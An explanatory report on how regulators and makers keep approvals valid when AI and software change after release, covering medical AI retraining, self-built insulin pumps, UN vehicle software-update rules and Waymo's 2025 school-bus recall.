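Tests before release can't show how a device will perform when a hospital buys a new scanner or begins to treat different patients. FDA expects makers to monitor their devices, but its public reporting system collects adverse events, which don't include a gradual loss of accuracy. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress has ordered FDA to assess whether it needs new powers to oversee AI devices after release. In September 2025, FDA asked the public for advice on measuring how these devices perform in real use.

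Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) propose *AEGIS*, software that would turn a change plan into automatic decisions. Whenever new data arrive, AEGIS retrains the model and tests it on a fixed set of patients excluded from training. It also compares the new data with older data and scores the drift from 0 to 1. In a trial on predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, AEGIS worked down a list of rules and applied the first that fit. The main rules were:

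| Finding | Decision on the new model |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity below 0.65 | Reject |
| Sensitivity below 0.66, specificity below 0.60, or sensitivity more than 0.015 below the first model's | Send to clinical review |
| Drift score between 0.30 and 0.70 | Approve with conditions |
| None of these | Approve |

AEGIS can also raise a separate alarm about the model already in use. This is useful because rejecting a new model doesn't make the old one safe. If both fail on the latest data, the hospital may have to stop using the software.

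The researchers ran eleven rounds on public hospital records, with 4,067 patients in the fixed test set. The first model had a sensitivity of 0.723. AEGIS gave approval in rounds with ordinary data from one hospital and conditional approval when the data came from another hospital. In the last round, the researchers corrupted the data from 25,000 patients. Sensitivity fell to 0.428, and AEGIS rejected the new model and issued an alarm. The researchers designed the later rounds to trigger particular decisions, so the results show that the rules work as written but not how often they would catch real problems.

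In one round, a model with a sensitivity of 0.702 went to clinical review because it was 0.021 below the first model. In the next round, a model with a sensitivity of 0.697 was approved, and an alarm was raised about the model in use. Afdideh and colleagues present this as a strength, because a risk in the field should speed up the replacement of the old model. They also report that a simpler set of rules, without the separate alarm, would have sent the 0.697 model to review. A hospital might reasonably prefer the simpler rules, because that model had lost more sensitivity than the one sent to review.

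Drift detection was also tested on real differences between two hospitals. With batches of 100 patients, the drift score separated the hospitals perfectly but did not cross the 0.30 threshold for a warning. It crossed the threshold in 11 percent of trials with 200 patients and in all trials with 500. There were no false alarms. An intensive care unit that admits 50 patients a month would need ten months to collect 500, by which time the warning might be of little use. A lower threshold would give earlier warnings but probably more false alarms.

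The score detects changes only in the model's inputs. If patients' measurements look the same but mean something different because the disease or its treatment has changed, the score can stay at zero. Detecting that kind of drift requires confirmed diagnoses, which arrive late.

The brain-scan experiment used software that outlines tumours, scored from 0 to 1 by how much its outlines overlap with those drawn by experts. Here AEGIS compared each new model with the last approved one and allowed no drop in score. The seventh model scored 0.742 on the fixed test set. AEGIS rejected the next five, which scored between 0.698 and 0.723, even though the scores available for newly arrived scans were all 0.90 or higher. A strict rule like this prevents decline on the old test set, but it can keep a hospital on a model that suits its current patients less well. Someone still has to decide whether the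 patients in the test set or the current patients matter more for the device's intended use.

AEGIS remains a proof of concept. The researchers used past data and simple models, chose illustrative thresholds, and did not measure how much work the reviews would create for clinicians.

### The European rule on substantial modification

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to planned changes. Before a high-risk AI system goes on sale, it must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Changes that the provider specified in advance and described in the technical documentation are exempt, as Khan and Saeed (2026) explain in *Governing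 medical AI under the EU AI Act*.

These rules do not yet apply to medical devices. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 set a new date of 2 August 2028 for AI-enabled devices that count as high-risk. Until then, updates in Europe fall under the existing Medical Device Regulation, which has no direct equivalent. Makers manage changes through their quality systems, overseen by notified bodies, the organisations that certify devices.

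The American exemption is more developed. FDA has published detailed advice and authorised dozens of plans, whereas the AI Act does not specify how precisely a provider must describe future changes. "Periodic retraining on new data" might be enough, or the provider might have to state the data sources, tests and pass marks. Harmonised standards may eventually settle this. In the meantime, Khan and Saeed take the cautious view that retraining is a substantial modification if it alters clinically relevant performance recorded in the documentation. On that reading, an update like Fibresolve's would need a new assessment unless the maker had described it in advance.

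The exemption is hardest to use when a device depends on another company's model. Khan and Saeed give the example of a symptom checker built on a general-purpose language model. If the developer retrains the model, the symptom checker may rank urgent cases differently. They would treat this as a substantial modification and have the provider return to the last validated version until a new assessment is complete. That works only if the developer still offers the old model, so they recommend contracts that require notice of such changes and specify how to revalidate the system.

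## Insulin pumps modified by their users

Some people with diabetes modify their own medical devices without a manufacturer's approval or an FDA-authorised plan. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it day and night. Too much insulin can cause seizures, unconsciousness or death, and too little can lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

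By the early 2010s a patient could wear both an insulin pump and a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor that measures glucose every few minutes, but still had to work out the doses. In 2013 a community called #WeAreNotWaiting formed to reduce this burden, especially at night, according to *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems*. Dana Lewis, who has type 1 diabetes, and her partner wrote an algorithm that linked older models of pump and monitor. They published the code for the system, OpenAPS, in 2015, according to The Hospitalist (2022). Anyone who wants to use OpenAPS has to build it. Other developers wrote Loop, an iPhone app, also in 2015, and AndroidAPS later brought OpenAPS to Android phones.

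The dosing algorithms are mostly predictive controllers, not learned models. People wrote the formulas, and the patient or a doctor chooses the settings. The modified pumps are relevant to learned systems because few other modifications to devices already in use are so well documented.

*A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) explains that Loop forecasts glucose from the insulin already delivered, the carbohydrates the user has entered, the recent trend, and a correction for recent forecasting errors. Loop then usually raises or lowers the pump's background flow of insulin to bring the forecast towards a target. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 50 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). If the forecast ends at 200 mg/dL and the target is 110, the patient needs (200 − 110)/50 = 1.8 more units.

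### Lost assurances and an overdose

An approved automated insulin system has a specific sensor, pump and controller that the maker has tested together. When a user replaces the controller, some of the test evidence still applies. For example, the pump's motor should still deliver the dose set by the controller. But the maker's evidence that those doses are safe no longer applies, because different software now sets them.

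A modified pump can still warn of an empty reservoir, but a warning of falling glucose may now depend on a phone that its owner has muted or forgotten to charge.

Security fixes can disable the modification. Loop first supported Medtronic pumps that accepted insecure remote commands. The weakness that let patients' phones control these pumps could also have let a stranger control them, and a fix that shut out strangers would probably have shut out Loop too. Patients therefore had a reason to keep old, unprotected pumps. In April 2019, after months of testing by the developers, Loop added support for a newer pump, the Omnipod.

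Incident reporting also fails, because FDA requires manufacturers to report serious injuries and a home-built system has no manufacturer. The number of users is uncertain too, so it is hard to calculate an injury rate from the reports that exist. Lum and colleagues used orders for the small radio bridge that the Loop app needed to estimate that it had up to 9,000 users.

In May 2019, the FDA warned patients against unauthorised diabetes devices and disclosed that one patient had needed medical treatment for an insulin overdose. The patient's sensor was authorised, but unauthorised software converted its signal into glucose values and sent them to an unauthorised dosing system, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Safety Communication* (2019). The dosing system received repeated false high values and gave too much insulin. For the patient in the example above, a reading 100 mg/dL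 too high adds two unneeded units to the dose, enough to lower a healthy glucose level of 120 mg/dL to 20 if nobody intervenes.

The FDA could not tell whether the converter had calculated the glucose values wrongly or the dosing software had misread its signal. Nobody had thoroughly tested the two together. The case shows how hard it can be to find the cause of an overdose when no one is responsible for the whole system. One report is not enough to tell how common such overdoses are.

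### Evidence on benefits and harms

The strongest evidence comes from CREATE, a randomised trial reported in *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside, Lewis and colleagues, 2022). The researchers assigned 44 patients to an open-source system and 53 to a pump and monitor without automated dosing. After 24 weeks, the open-source group's time in the target glucose range (70 to 180 mg/dL) had risen from 61.2 to 71.2 percent, while the control group's had fallen from 57.7 to 54.5 percent. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 9.2 to 18.8), or more than three hours a day.

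Neither group had a case of ketoacidosis or severe hypoglycaemia (glucose so low that the patient needs help). This is weak evidence about rare harms, because 44 people over 24 weeks is only about 20 person-years. By the calculation used for ghost braking, zero events in that time are compatible with a true rate of up to about 15 per 100 person-years.

CREATE also tested just one configuration: a modified AndroidAPS 2.8, a pre-production pump and a Dexcom G6 sensor. The result supports the general approach but can't rule out new faults in later releases. *Analysis of "Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System"* (Wilkinson and de Bock, 2023) discusses another randomised trial of AndroidAPS, which raised no safety concerns but had only 20 participants and lasted four weeks.

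Lum and colleagues followed far more people, but without a control group. Among 558 new Loop users aged 1 to 71, average time in range rose from 67 to 73 percent over six months. Participants had 51 severe lows, or 18.7 per 100 person-years, compared with a reported rate of 181 per 100 person-years in the three months before they joined. The true improvement may be smaller, since participants had to recall the earlier events but answered weekly questions about the later ones, and some may have started Loop because of an unusually bad period. Most were well off and already had good glucose control.

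Only one of the 51 events was attributed to Loop, a rate of about one per 273 person-years. At that rate, the chance of such an event occurring during CREATE was 7 percent. Participants in the Loop study used several variants of the software, so a fault in one variant might not show up in the study's averages. Also, 77 people stopped sending Loop data, most without explanation.

The Canadian study *Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes to a commercial hybrid* (Hejla, Hawke and colleagues, 2026) compared the records of 143 young people who used Loop, AndroidAPS or a related app with those of 55 who used Tandem's commercial t:slim system. After 18 months, time in range was 62.1 percent with open-source software and 61.9 percent with Tandem's. However, only 30 open-source users and 33 Tandem users had time-in-range data at that point, and the confidence interval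 for the difference ran from about −6 to +6 percentage points. One person in each group had a severe low. A diabetes clinic had built and supported the open-source systems, so the results may not apply to people who build and maintain their systems alone.

On this evidence, open-source dosing helps many of the people who choose it. The American and European diabetes associations now recommend that doctors support these users. The evidence is much weaker for any particular combination of app version, pump and sensor.

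### Approving exchangeable parts

FDA's alternative to home-built combinations is to authorise parts that patients can combine safely. It has created three classes of moderate-risk device: integrated glucose monitors, pumps that accept commands from a separate controller, and the controllers themselves. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) sets the rules for controllers, which include a response to each of the lost assurances:

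| Lost assurance | Requirement for an interoperable controller |
|---|---|
| Testing as one system | Performance specifications for connected sensors and pumps, and a strategy for ensuring that each device meets them |
| Alarms | Exchange of information on battery, reservoir and faults; a record of alarms and of users' acknowledgements |
| Security fixes | Secure pairing and a safe way to update the controller |
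| Incident reporting | An agreed plan for who investigates and reports problems, and logs of every command and lost connection |

A controller may normally work only with sensors and pumps that FDA has cleared in the matching classes. It must also stay safe when it receives out-of-range data or loses its connection.

Under these rules, a safety guarantee can remain valid when a sensor or pump is replaced. The controller's maker argues that dosing is safe with any sensor that meets the sensor requirements and any pump that meets the pump requirements. That argument already covers a new sensor that meets the requirements, so the sensor's maker doesn't need to repeat the controller's clinical study.

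This lets regulators review 12 parts (four sensors, five pumps and three controllers) instead of the 60 complete systems they can form. Engineers still have to check all 27 pairings of a controller with a sensor or pump to make sure the two can communicate. The weak point is the claim about every member of A and P, because a study uses only a few of them and the requirements may leave out a property on which the controller depends.

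### From home-built Loop to an approved product

Tidepool, a non-profit organisation, turned Loop into an approved controller. FDA cleared the resulting iPhone app, Tidepool Loop, in January 2023, according to documents published by Innolitics, a consultancy. FDA reviewed in advance Tidepool's procedures and pass marks for adding pumps, much as it does with a PCCP, and the clearance doesn't name a pump. Tidepool may not distribute the app until a pump has passed.

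Tidepool's engineers put the code for each pump or sensor in a separate plug-in, so that adding a device should not require changes to the dosing code. They tested the controller with simulated devices, which let them create errors on demand, such as a low battery, and planned further tests for each real device. More than 2,900 automated tests ran on every build to catch regressions.

The clinical evidence came from the study of home-built Loop, this time including people who already used it. Of the 872 participants, only 175 matched the patients, insulins and range of settings for which Tidepool wanted clearance. Over six months, they had 42.3 severe lows per 100 person-years, compared with a reported 192 before they started Loop. Their rate on Loop was more than twice the rate Lum and colleagues found among new users, though only 14 people had such events, so the difference could be partly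 chance. Still, the lower average from the wider group was not a substitute for a rate measured under the approved use.

The FDA intended to order a study after launch to settle the remaining uncertainty, but Tidepool had no pump to launch with. According to DiabetesWise's *Tidepool Loop*, Tidepool and Medtronic had dropped their joint project, and Insulet, which makes the Omnipod, was concentrating on its own system. The rules allow companies to make parts that work together but don't require them to.

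Another company, DEKA, then rewrote the controller in a different programming language and moved it from the phone into a pump. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes how DEKA ran both versions through about a million simulated days and got equivalent results on 99.76 percent of them. DEKA reviewed all of the remaining 2,400 or so days and traced the differences to rounding, which occasionally pushed a number over a threshold. A rounding error had also thrown off Patriot's tracking, but DEKA's engineers found the discrepancies before release.

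FDA accepted the old clinical evidence for the new product, although that evidence came from patients who had used home-built software, mostly with Omnipod pumps, and the new product runs different code inside a DEKA pump. The simulations make this reasonable, but they can't resolve a clinical question that the original study left open. FDA recognised this and said it would also order a post-market study of DEKA's controller, since the one planned for Tidepool Loop had not begun.

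### Faults that an interface can miss

Recent recalls of approved products show how systems can still fail where their parts meet. None of them involved modifications by users.

In February 2024 the pump maker Tandem released version 2.7 of its t:connect iPhone app, which displays pump data and offers limited control of the pump. A bug made the app crash and restart repeatedly, and the constant Bluetooth traffic drained the pump's battery. At least 224 people reported complications, according to Popular Science's *FDA issues recall for diabetes app after over 200 reported injuries*. The pump's low-battery alarms worked but didn't prevent the injuries. Tandem announced a patch on 27 March, 44 days after the release. The design evidently assumed that a phone would not contact the pump too often. An interface can specify the content of every message correctly and still not limit how often messages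 are sent.

Gaps in sensor data can cause dosing errors. One remedy is a fixed fallback. After 20 minutes without sensor data, the Omnipod 5 delivers no more than the patient's programmed background insulin, according to its clearance documents on Innolitics. Errors can also occur after the connection returns. In February 2025 Tandem recalled version 7.9 of its pump software because it could misjudge the glucose trend across a gap if the reading before or after the gap was above 255 mg/dL. The pump could then give too much or too little insulin, even if every sensor reading was accurate. FDA listed the cause as a "Software Design Change". A storage limit may have been involved, since 255 is the largest whole number that eight bits can hold, but the recall notice doesn't mention one.

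That fault reached few patients. RegDataLab's *Z-1519-2025 Class I Ongoing* (2025) and *Z-1520-2025 Class I Ongoing* (2025), both copies of FDA data, list 63 pumps of one model and 85 of another. A recall that August covered 122,958 units. Versions 7.9.0.1 and 7.10.1 could give an unexpected correction dose when the pump was paired with a Dexcom G7 sensor, according to RegDataLab's *Z-0232-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2025). Exchangeable parts are supposed to rule out faults limited to one type of sensor, and this one is a good reason to repeat regression tests with every supported sensor after each update.

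Alarms are difficult to assign to one part of a pump system. A Medtronic controller that FDA cleared in February 2026 has no user interface, so its warnings have to come from the pump or an app, according to the clearance documents on Innolitics (2026). Phone settings can silence warnings from an app. Reinstalling Medtronic's InPen app, which works with an insulin pen, deleted the permission that let alerts sound on a muted phone, according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0958-2026*. Some Tandem Mobi pumps stopped delivering insulin because they wrongly detected a fault in their own alarm system, a failure of the motor that makes them vibrate, according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0427-2026* (2025).

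The users of these products at least had a company to trace the fault, contact them and send a correction. The FDA reports that Tandem notified Mobi customers in October 2025 and offered a free update, version 7.9.0.2. People who build their own systems depend on volunteers for this, and have to notice the warning and install the new version themselves. But according to Tandem Diabetes Care's *Tandem Mobi System*, version 7.9 is available only for pumps still under warranty. Older pumps may therefore remain on earlier releases, and the makers of compatible sensors have to keep testing with those releases or stop supporting them.

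## Cars: keeping type approval valid after a software update

In Europe, Japan and many other places, a car maker needs type approval before it can sell a new model. A government authority examines a representative vehicle, usually with help from a test organisation, and approves the type. The maker can then sell any number of cars that match it. Steering, braking and many other systems each have their own UN regulation and approval, and countries that apply a regulation recognise each other's approvals. In the United States, makers certify their own vehicles and regulators act mainly after problems appear, as they did after a 2025 Waymo software release made robotaxis pass stopped school buses.

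An update sent overnight to a million cars can make them all differ from the type the authority examined. UN Regulation 156, which deals with this problem, took effect on 22 January 2021 (Official Journal of the European Union, *UN Regulation No 156*, 2021). GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks UN vehicle rules, lists 61 parties to the regulation (*UN Regulation No. 156*). The 01 series of amendments became binding on 4 June 2026 (United Nations, *Amendements au Règlement de l’ONU N° 156*, 2026).

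### What the maker must do for each update

The original text, reproduced in Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, covers cars, lorries, trailers and farm vehicles that permit software updates. Its definition of an update includes a change of settings. The maker must first show an authority that it has sound procedures for preparing and delivering updates. The authority then issues a certificate valid for up to three years. Before approving a vehicle type, the authority also tests a sample vehicle to check that the maker has done what its documents describe.

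For each update, the maker then has to:

1. Identify the vehicles that should receive it.
2. Check that it is compatible with the last known software and hardware of those vehicles.
3. Work out which other systems depend on the updated one, and whether the update affects any approved system or anything else the vehicle needs to run safely.
4. Seek an extension of the approval, or a new one, if the update affects what the authority approved. The authority can accept the change on the existing evidence or require a new test report.
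5. Record the update's purpose, the configuration before and after it, the systems it may affect, and confirmation that it passed verification and validation.
6. Inform the user of the purpose, the changes, the installation time and any functions that will be unavailable meanwhile.

The third step is a change impact analysis. The maker must consider whether "test results no longer cover the vehicle after modification". The maker compares the updated car with the approved version, as the Pentagon does with modified weapons.

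The second step is reliable only if the maker's records are accurate. If a garage has fitted a different sensor since the car last connected, the "last known" configuration is wrong. The regulation addresses part of this problem by requiring a skilled person to be present or in control when a wireless update involves skilled work, such as recalibrating a sensor.

The maker is also the first to judge whether an update affects an approval. If it decides that nothing relevant has changed, the authority might not review the update before drivers install it. The authority can inspect the records later and can withdraw the maker's certificate if the procedures no longer meet the rules.

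### What the vehicle must do

The vehicle needs protection against fake or corrupted updates. For wireless updates, it must also have enough power to finish the installation and to recover from a failure. After a failed or interrupted installation, it must restore the previous version or enter a safe state, which the regulation defines as an operating mode "without an unreasonable level of risk". The two storage slots described for drones are one way to meet this requirement.

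If driving during an update might be unsafe, the manufacturer must ensure that nobody can drive the car until the update finishes. The user must then be able to find out whether the update succeeded and what it changed.

These safeguards cover updates that fail to install, but not updates that install correctly and then make the car brake too late. To restore the old software, the maker would probably have to treat the rollback as another update and repeat the six steps.

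### A number that links software to an approval

Regulation 156 defines an RX Software Identification Number, or RXSWIN, where X stands for the number of another UN regulation. Steering comes under Regulation 79, so the R79SWIN identifies all the software relevant to the steering approval, even if it is spread over several computers. The maker keeps a register of the software versions behind each number, with checksums or similar data to detect alterations. Inspectors can read the number through the car's standard diagnostic port.

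*UN Regulation 156 Software Update & Software Updates Management System* (Zastrow, 2021) gives an example in which an update changes a car's R79SWIN from 0023 to 0024. Zastrow, a regulation expert at the car maker Stellantis, doesn't describe the software, so the details below are invented.

Suppose a car can steer itself along a motorway lane. For approval, the maker declared that the car's sideways acceleration while steering itself would be at most 2 metres per second squared. Update A makes the steering computer store fault codes faster. Update B raises the declared limit to 2.5. The tightest bend the car can follow at speed v has a radius of v²/a, where a is the limit, so update B reduces that radius at 100 km/h from 386 metres to 309.

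| | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|
| Steering software | Version 5.1 becomes 5.2 | Version 5.2 becomes 6.0 |
| Effect on the approval | None | Old tests don't cover the new limit |
| Steering approval | Extension 00 still applies | The authority grants extension 01 after new tests |
| R79SWIN | Stays at 0023 | Changes to 0024 |

After update A, two cars that both show 0023 may be running different software. The number therefore identifies what the authority approved, not the car's exact configuration. It can help an inspector find a car with unauthorised steering software, but a crash investigator would also need the software versions.

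Now suppose the maker retrains the model that finds lane markings in the camera image but doesn't change the declared limit. The number has to change only if the new software leads to an extension or a new approval. If the maker concludes that the retrained model still meets every requirement, the car will still show 0023, even if the model has started to mistake strips of tar for lane markings.

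The original regulation did not require every vehicle type to use these numbers. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2024) describes draft amendments that would have made them compulsory. On one reading, set out in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, the amended regulation requires a number for every approval that the maker assesses during an update, unless the maker plans no updates for that system. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026), OICA, the international association of car makers, doubted in February 2026 that adding provisions on these numbers to every UN regulation would achieve much, and warned of circular references between the regulations. France replied that the UN's vehicle forum had requested the work.

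### Why an audit can miss a worse model

Regulation 156 works through audits. The VCA, Britain's approval authority, explains in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that it assesses the maker's management system and interviews the people involved, which is very different from its work under conventional regulations. The maker has to show that its verification and validation methods are appropriate, but the regulation sets no pass marks. It doesn't specify how many pedestrians a retrained detector must recognise, or require the new model to be at least as safe as the old one.

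Audits can still prevent serious mistakes. A maker that sent retrained models to customers without regression tests would struggle to defend its procedures. The required tracing of dependencies would also have shown that the detectors in Wu and colleagues' depth-model experiment needed retesting.

The regulations for individual systems include tests, and an authority can ask for them to be repeated, but passing them again is limited evidence about a learned model. Suppose an approval test consists of 20 staged crossings, and retraining raises a detector's failure rate in such scenes from 1 percent to 5 percent. The retrained model has a 36 percent chance of passing all 20 runs (0.95²⁰), compared with 82 percent for the old one. The same 20 runs would provide even less evidence about ghost braking.

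### Safety cases for automated driving

The UN has since written rules that require much more evidence about how automated driving systems behave. These systems perform the whole driving task while switched on. The UN's vehicle forum adopted the rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One of the two versions, UN Regulation 185, is for countries in the type-approval agreement and is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries on 30 July, and the regulation will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. The other version, a global technical regulation, is for a separate agreement that includes the United States. Each country then decides how much of it to put into national law, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment*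 (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, both versions rely more on safety management, a safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. The maker must test its system in simulation, on a track and on real roads (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). Its safety case must then show that the system drives at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". After cars go on sale, the maker must notify authorities promptly of critical events and report periodically on wider trends.

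These rules fill part of the gap for driverless cars. A maker that retrains its model has a documented argument to check against the new version, and monitoring may reveal errors that its tests missed. In comments on the draft, Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, said that requiring both safety management and a safety case helps keep assurances up to date as systems change. It also warned that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" if US regulators adopted them without independent assessment.

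The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents American car makers, supported the global version overall but found the draft unclear about how to manage changes to a system's operating domain after certification. It also objected that nobody can yet measure the standard of a competent and careful driver. Without an agreed measure, two authorities could reach opposite conclusions about whether the same retrained model's safety case still holds.

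GlobalAutoRegs reports that the drafters' list of remaining work from May 2026 includes "system updates and thresholds". It also reports that a guidance document from November covers the structure of safety cases and monitoring after sale.

Regulation 185 also excludes cars that only assist a human driver. Some of these come under Regulation 171, which has its own sections on monitoring and software identification (EUR-Lex, *UN Regulation No 171*, 2024). For an ordinary car with automatic emergency braking, the main safeguards are still the audit under Regulation 156 and the braking system's own tests.

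### How quickly monitoring could expose a bad update

Crashes are too rare to show quickly that an update has made cars less safe. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 robotaxis, each car drives 300 km a day and crashes once per million kilometres on average. If an update raised the crash rate by half, the operator would need roughly 30 million km of driving, or 100 days, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5 percent significance level. The operator might have installed several more updates by then.

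Counting near-crashes as well as crashes can shorten the wait. A European Commission paper described by GlobalAutoRegs used recordings of ordinary driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. If the robotaxi fleet had the same ratio of near-crashes to crashes, and the update increased both by half, counting both would cut the wait to about three weeks. The paper also tested warning signs. One of them, the distance to the vehicle ahead, separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. But the recordings show human drivers, and a robotaxi may fail in ways that a short following distance doesn't predict.

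Event counts are of little use without the distance driven, so Consumer Reports wants makers to report how far cars travel with the system switched on. To judge an update, authorities would also need these figures separately for each release.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed adding such early indicators to the UN rules, along with a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the Commission also wants to explicitly link findings from vehicles in service to a review of their approval. This would help with drift as well as bad updates.

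### Approving the company or the model

In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed a different way to handle frequent model updates. Authorities would audit a maker's "AI management system", including how it handles data, training, validation and changes, partly to avoid having to approve a model again after each update. GlobalAutoRegs also describes the proposal.

The Dutch idea would save time, and a well-run company probably does produce safer updates. But it would apply Regulation 156's method to the changes it handles worst. An FDA change plan also lets the maker skip a new submission, but only for listed changes that pass tests with fixed pass marks. The Dutch idea would be stronger with similar limits.

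Japan has raised the problem of end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to deciding how to drive. In its paper, Japan points out that outsiders have little insight into such a model's decisions and may be unable to reproduce them after an accident. Change impact analysis is also of little use, since the model is the only component and retraining changes it. Japan proposes to identify the specific issues before amending the rules.

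### Parts, conversions and divided responsibility

UN experts are also considering whether authorities should approve some parts separately from the car, as they already do for tyres and lights. A paper by the UK and its approval authority examines this option for whole automated driving systems. A supplier could have its system audited once and sell it to several car makers, much as an interoperable insulin controller can work with several pumps. The paper warns that the requirements would be hard to divide, that suppliers might withhold information, and that legal responsibility could become unclear. It suggests that validation should still take place in vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it was still undecided in May 2026 how software identification numbers should apply to separately approved parts.

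Vehicles built in stages raise a related problem. One company may build the chassis and cab of an ambulance, and another may add the body and medical equipment. The second company may move a sensor or add a tonne of weight, and the first may later send an update that it tested only on the original vehicle. The compatibility check would be meaningful only if the two companies shared configuration records. VCA lists July 2026 as the EU date for applying Regulation 156 to new complete vehicles, but July 2029 for those that a second company completes.

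Authorities can also divide responsibility. Germany reported a case in which one authority had certified a maker's update procedures and another had approved the vehicle, which caused problems with assessment and enforcement. It proposed that the same authority do both. The UK replied that this would have "huge consequences" for makers that use several authorities, and suggested better information exchange as a short-term solution. Experts were still reviewing proposals on this in September.

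They have also discussed how long approvals should remain valid. Under the original text, a vehicle's approval stays valid when the maker's certificate expires. This protects owners from losing their cars' approval because of a company's lapsed paperwork, but it also lets a car remain approved when its maker no longer has certified procedures for updating it.

### When a maker stops supporting an old model

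The original regulation governs the updates a maker chooses to send but does not require the maker to keep sending them. When support ends, the car keeps its last release and its approval, but security weaknesses go unfixed and a locked perception model is not updated to handle new road markings or unfamiliar vehicles. The American electric car maker Fisker filed for bankruptcy in 2024, and its customers formed an owners' association to help keep the cars running.

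The authority and the maker must keep the approval documents for at least ten years after production of the type ends. But a car built in the last month of production could easily stay on the road for fifteen years, and anyone who wanted to change its software in the last five might have no official record of what the authority approved.

Ending production can also make it harder for a maker to keep updating its cars, because an update that affects an approved system needs an extension of the approval, and the approved type is no longer in production. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026) describes a remedy in which production would not count as "definitively discontinued" while the maker was still obtaining extensions for updates to registered cars.

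The same proposal would let makers obtain separate approvals for the software of registered cars and new ones. For example, a maker might fit a sharper camera to new cars in 2028 while cars from 2024 keep the old one. Separate approvals would let the maker update the older cars using evidence from their own camera, without repeating tests unnecessarily. Revisions to the proposal were still under discussion in September 2026. They could make long-term support easier, but they would not require makers to provide it.

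## Waymo's 2025 release that made robotaxis pass stopped school buses

The United States does not require type approval for vehicles, so Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, could install new software in its robotaxis without a federal regulator examining it first. A release dated 20 August 2025 made some of the robotaxis drive past school buses that had stopped for children. Every US state requires traffic in both directions to stop for a school bus on a two-lane road without a median (Blad, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, 2026).

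### Two parts that worked separately

Waymo described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the regulator, NHTSA. Its driving software already had a feature that moves the car when the software calculates that the car is obstructing a priority vehicle, such as a public bus or school bus. The August release changed a different part of the software, which predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as obstructing that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on while the school bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

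Waymo has not published how the predictions changed, but a hypothetical case shows how two parts that work well separately can fail together. Suppose the feature moves the car to make room for a bus whenever the software estimates a more than 50 percent chance that the bus is about to pull away. As the last child climbs aboard, the old method gives 30 percent and the new one gives 70 percent. The bus leaves ten seconds later, so the new estimate may well be the better one. Moving would be right for a city bus, but with a school bus the car has to wait until the driver turns off the lights, however soon the bus will leave.

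A test of the prediction method alone would compare its forecasts with what the buses did, and the new method would score well. A test of the priority feature alone would probably use recorded or simulated forecasts like those of the old method, and the feature would work as before. Even a test of the complete car could miss the fault if it ended when the car stopped, because the error came afterwards. Testers needed to run the new release through the whole encounter, until the bus had left.

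Change impact analysis would have helped little in choosing that test. Most driving decisions depend on predictions about other road users, so a list of affected functions would have included nearly every function, including the priority feature.

The fault was also rare. Waymo knew of 12 related police citations, all between 25 September and 14 November. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), its cars were driving about two million miles a week, so there was one citation per 1.2 million miles. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January 2026 that the cars met thousands of school buses a week. If they met 2,000 a week that autumn, there was one citation per 1,200 encounters, and 100 ordinary encounters on a test track would have had about an 8 percent chance of revealing the fault. The true rate was higher, because police cite only the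 cars that somebody saw or filmed, but a test with a handful of staged stops could still easily have missed the fault.

### Eight weeks from the first event to the fix

The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm retracted. Waymo's monitoring detected this, and engineers later identified it as the first known case. On the same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around the front of a stopped bus, close to students getting off. A media report about the Atlanta car led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October.

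In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in how often its cars passed stopped school buses, found the cause and wrote a fix. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to release it as a hotfix, an update outside the normal release schedule. Waymo installed the hotfix in stages from 5 to 17 November. On 2 December its Safety Board decided on a recall, which in American law is a formal admission of a defect and does not require anyone to bring a car back. The recall covered 3,067 cars, all already running the new software. There had been no collisions.

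The fleet drove roughly 16 million miles in the eight weeks between the first known event and the last installation of the hotfix. Part of the delay was unavoidable, since engineers have to see several odd events before they can tell that a release is at fault. Installing the hotfix in stages limited the harm that a bad hotfix could do, but it also left the known fault on the road for longer. The last of the 12 citations dates from three days before the rollout ended.

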